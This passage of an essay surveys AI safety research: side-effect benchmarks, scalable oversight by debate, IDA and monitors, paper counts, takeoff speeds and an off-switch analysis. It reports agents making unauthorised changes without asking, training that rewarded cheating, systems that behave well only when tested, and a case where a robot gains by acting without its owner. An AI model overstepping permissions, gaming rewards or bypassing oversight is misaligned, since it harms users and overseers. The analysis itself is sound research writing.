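Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. An agent asked to cancel one meeting, for example, might cancel the whole series. Eleven models, none of them from the newest generation, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both usually completed the task. The models did worst on ambiguous requests. When two emails fitted the user's description, for instance, the agent was supposed to ask which one the user meant, but the models made changes without asking in 38.8% of ambiguous tasks.

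A policy of asking for confirmation cut the damage by 52% to 71% in the three models tested with it, but their task completion rates were also 13 to 17 percentage points lower.

This benchmark avoids the old problem of defining "change" by listing what the user has allowed in each task. Such a list is feasible for a calendar but not for an office full of furniture, and even for a calendar people can disagree about what belongs on it. Three outside annotators reached a clear majority on 78 of the changes they reviewed and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but they reached no majority on some others.

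*Task Success Is Not Enough* cites neither the 2016 paper nor any of the penalties that followed it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), from the same month, does connect newer safeguards to that earlier work. These safeguards give each action only the permissions it needs, or block actions that are hard to reverse, which is close to what Krakovna and colleagues wanted from their penalty.

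### Scalable oversight, from rare rewards to AI judges

Amodei and colleagues suggested that experiments on scalable oversight start with training an agent to balance a pole on a cart while showing it the reward in only 10% of episodes. If it learned almost as fast as usual, researchers could move on to video games, and then to tasks in which people supplied the rare rewards.

Learning from people became a standard method. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and trained a reward model to predict their choices. The model gives each clip a score, r, and predicts:

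chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If clip A scores two points more than clip B, the model predicts that 88% of people will prefer clip A. The agent then trains on the model's scores, so people need to judge only a small fraction of what it does. OpenAI applied much the same method to written answers when it trained InstructGPT. The method doesn't help when people can't tell which answer is better.

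For those cases, researchers use AI to help the judge. In debate, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers, and researchers hope that a person will recognise a subtle flaw once a model has pointed it out. Researchers have proved that honesty is a winning strategy in some such games, but training doesn't always find it. In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model. Developers train a new model to imitate the team, then repeat the process with the new model as the assistant.

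Shah and colleagues call this kind of work "amplified oversight". They want feedback as good as a person would give after understanding all the reasons for the AI's output. Because such feedback takes a lot of work, they would have a lightweight monitor read everything and send on only the most suspicious cases. They think overseers can manage systems moderately more capable than themselves, but they don't claim this for superintelligence. Engels and colleagues estimated that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time with a gap of 400 points, which is a reason for caution even about the moderate case.

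Researchers have begun to combine the two lines of research. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from Turner's penalty but lets other scoring functions replace the attainable scores. It also adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a formal guarantee about how often violations occur.

### Which classes attracted the work?

In 2022, Toner and Acharya tried to measure the research in each class. They used interpretability as the category closest to assurance, and reward learning, in which a system learns its objective from people, as the one closest to specification. They searched for keywords, found clusters of papers that cited one another, and read samples to estimate how many papers were relevant. Eight clusters passed this check, with 15,197 papers in total.

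| Area | Nearest class | Papers in the clusters | Relevant papers, from the sampled shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Robustness | 6,154 | About 5,600 |
| Interpretability | Assurance | 5,004 | About 4,200 |
| Reward learning | Specification | 4,039 | About 2,500 to 2,900 |

(The range in the last row comes from two tables in the study that give different shares.)

More than two thirds of the robustness papers belonged to one cluster, which was almost entirely about adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a model. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of that topic had drawn people away from related problems. But their method may exaggerate the imbalance. They left out the keyword "distributional shift" because so many other papers use it, and they had no keyword for side effects. They also found that much of the reward-learning work aimed to make robots more responsive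 to their users rather than to prevent specification failures.

A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences by title and abstract. It found 2,328 safety papers, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability was the largest of 17 topics, with 657 papers. Scalable oversight had 164 and the safety of interacting AI systems had 45. The count had no category for side effects, so any papers about them are either under other headings or missing from the count.

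The conference count omits preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety research appears, and one of the 2026 conferences hadn't yet taken place. Toner and Acharya's 15,197 papers made up less than 1% of AI research, but that is a share of the whole field, not just of the leading conferences. ETO, a research-data project at CSET, mentions about 30,000 English-language safety articles over five years in *Who cares about trust*. These totals differ mostly because their definitions differ, so comparisons within a single count are more reliable than comparisons between counts.

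### What a class name does

Once a problem has a name, researchers who have never met can work on it and compare results, as they did with side effects between 2016 and 2021. When part of the problem returned under the name "collateral damage", researchers who didn't use the old name could easily miss the earlier work on baselines and reversibility.

Names also affect funding. Toner and Acharya took their categories partly from DeepMind's three classes and partly from a list of example topics for an AI fellowship run by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. In the conference count, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy and 10 credit the next largest philanthropic funder. A topic on such a list probably has a better chance of getting a grant, and Toner and Acharya used the same list to help decide what to count.

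Problems that belong to several classes are easier to neglect. Shah and colleagues have no separate category for loss of control. They treat it as misuse if people cause it deliberately, as misalignment if the AI system takes control against people's wishes, and as a structural risk if people gradually hand over control. This makes sense for a laboratory that groups risks by remedy, but they leave structural risks out of their plan, so somebody else has to work on gradual loss of control.

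Other problems lie outside the technical classes. CSET's series on AI safety leaves out how to fit a system into existing networks and how to train its operators, though CSET says both deserve attention. A government that funded only the three classes in the series would miss much of what went wrong in the Uber and Tesla crashes. The Hugging Face breach depended on hundreds of agents working together, which is the subject of about 2% of the conference safety papers.

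### Who will meet the problem first?

Beliefs about takeoff can change which research is worth doing even if everyone agrees on the classes. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in 2022 in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*.

He argues that in a fast takeoff, the danger of AI taking over never looks much more obvious than it did when he was writing. Few people who aren't already worried about it will have a reason to work on it, so those who are must do most of the research. They face an ordinary technical problem that somebody has to solve in time.

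In a slow takeoff, many parts of the problem appear first in weaker systems that companies want to sell, so companies will do a lot of the work to make their products viable. Researchers who look further ahead should then work on what those companies will neglect. To choose a project, they have to predict what will become obvious to other people, and when, as well as judge the technical question.

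Shlegeris applied this to scalable oversight. He had thought of debate and IDA as inventions that nobody would use without safety researchers, but he came to expect developers to use simple versions by default, because anyone with a good model will naturally ask it to help check the next one. He sums this up in a slogan he calls slightly exaggerated, "IDA is futurism, not a proposal". On this view, IDA's inventors analyzed how far a natural practice could go.

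Much of this has come true. Developers train models on human ratings and use other models to score answers. OpenAI automatically monitors its models' reasoning and has used agents to attack its own defences. Shah and colleagues expect AI to help run experiments, build datasets and model rewards. They also point out that capability research needs the same help, so both kinds of research will probably speed up at similar rates.

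The July breach complicates the advice to look for what industry will neglect, because a company can meet a problem early, and even have the right tool, without solving it. Reward hacking was a famous problem with an obvious commercial cost, yet OpenAI's training still rewarded cheating. An alert also reached the staff on call, who let the test continue. Researchers looking for neglected problems might have dismissed both reward hacking and the handling of alerts, because a large company had good reason to deal with them. Shlegeris did allow for such failures, since he wasn't sure that developers would use the obvious techniques to their limits.

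The conference count supports a broader version of his prediction. In 2019, 5 of 9 safety papers were linked to a safety organisation or funder that the study tracked. By 2026 only 150 of 954 were, so most of the growth came from other researchers. But the tracked organisations include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so this doesn't show that the leading AI companies took over the work. By the study's own estimate, it missed about a tenth of affiliations.

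### The assumption behind testing on today's systems

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan depends on the assumption that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, which Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity. The assumption allows for some surprises, as long as they are not too large, frequent or general. A sudden improvement in one narrow skill would be acceptable, because the system's other weaknesses would still limit what it could do. The assumption would fail if a system went in one step from being unable to do many complex tasks to doing them reliably.

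Very fast progress is consistent with the assumption if research effort grows equally fast. But Shah and colleagues would then need AI to speed up safety work by a similar amount.

They offer four kinds of evidence:

- Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying to improve. The work splits into many smaller problems, and solving one usually leaves others in the way.
- Broad measures of AI ability have been fairly predictable. One study forecast combined benchmark scores to within 20 percentage points when computing power grew tenfold.
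- Individual skills sometimes jump, but hardly ever from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. Shah and colleagues found only a few such cases, including two in which training used roughly ten times as much computing power or more.
- They find the specific arguments for a future jump weak, including the argument that AI will cross some threshold at which many abilities appear together.

Some apparent jumps come from the way people score a test. Suppose a task counts as solved only if ten independent steps are all correct. As the chance of getting each step right rises from 80% to 90% and then 98%, the chance of solving the task rises from 11% to 35% and then 82%. Progress looks gradual when measured by single steps. Shah and colleagues concede that people often care about the whole task, as the owner of a power grid would. Finding a smoother measure afterwards is little help to people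 who needed a warning beforehand.

There is good evidence against a leap from today's systems to superintelligence in one ordinary training run, but weaker evidence against smaller surprises. An error of 20 percentage points could be the difference between a system that usually fails at a dangerous task and one that often succeeds. The studies also mostly vary model size while keeping the software around the model fixed. If outsiders discover a much better way to use a model that is already on sale, its abilities could jump for all its users at once, without any new safety tests.

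If the assumption holds, researchers can test their methods on current systems, correct them as capabilities grow, and prepare only for abilities they can foresee. For example, they could strengthen the isolation of test environments before models become able to copy themselves out. The assumption also lets Shah and colleagues postpone work on some dangers, including those specific to superintelligence and those of a system that edits its own program.

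If this assumption is false, the dangers that Shah and colleagues left for later could arrive before anyone has studied them. Tests on the previous model would reveal little about the next, and developers would need much wider safety margins. Emergency efforts might deal with an occasional surprise, but Shah and colleagues say that protecting against arbitrarily large ones would become impractical.

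Shah and colleagues' decision to defer "goal drift", in which a system's goals change as it reasons and learns during use, already needs another look. They deferred it partly because AI was poor at picking up new skills on the spot, and cited the ARC-AGI puzzles, which were designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model had a verified score of 97.5% on the first version of the test. This weakens one of the reasons for waiting, though it doesn't show that the model's goals drift. Shah and colleagues had said that researchers should keep watching AI's ability to pick up new skills to judge whether to keep waiting.

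### Research that does not rely on iteration

The case for more theoretical work is that trial and error fails in some situations, either because the first serious failure is irreversible or because a system behaves well only when it recognises a test. Researchers then couldn't rely on having watched earlier versions fail, and would need some other reason to trust a design.

Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals and decisions, look for such reasons. In one line of work that Amodei and colleagues mention, researchers study when an agent would let a person switch it off. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 70% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 30% chance of losing her 10. Acting at once is worth 4 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and can stop it, asking her is worth 7 on average,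 because she would allow the plan only if it is good. A robot that is uncertain about its plan and aims to do what she wants therefore has a reason to let her switch it off.

The calculation also shows when the robot no longer has a reason to ask its owner. If she misjudges a fraction e of both good and bad plans, asking her is worth 7 − 10e, so the robot does better by acting alone once she is wrong more than 30% of the time. A robot that is certain its plan is good expects to gain nothing by asking, whether or not the plan is good. Finding this result did not require building a dangerous robot, and it holds at any takeoff speed.

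It doesn't show how to give a neural network its owner's goals or the right kind of uncertainty. That is the main objection to this kind of research, whose proofs concern idealised agents and rest on assumptions that may fail in the systems companies build. Shah and colleagues also doubt that approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees will be ready in time. They concentrate on methods that fit into current training and could be adopted quickly, though they think agent foundations and formal methods deserve investment too.

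Very little published research is of this kind. Agent foundations accounts for 27 of the 2,328 conference papers, or about 1%, although this count leaves out work that appears only in reports and online. The low share could be a problem in a fast takeoff, because theory can take many years and the first clear sign that researchers need it might come too late for them to begin. A low share would be reasonable if they could expand the work once experiments began to fail.
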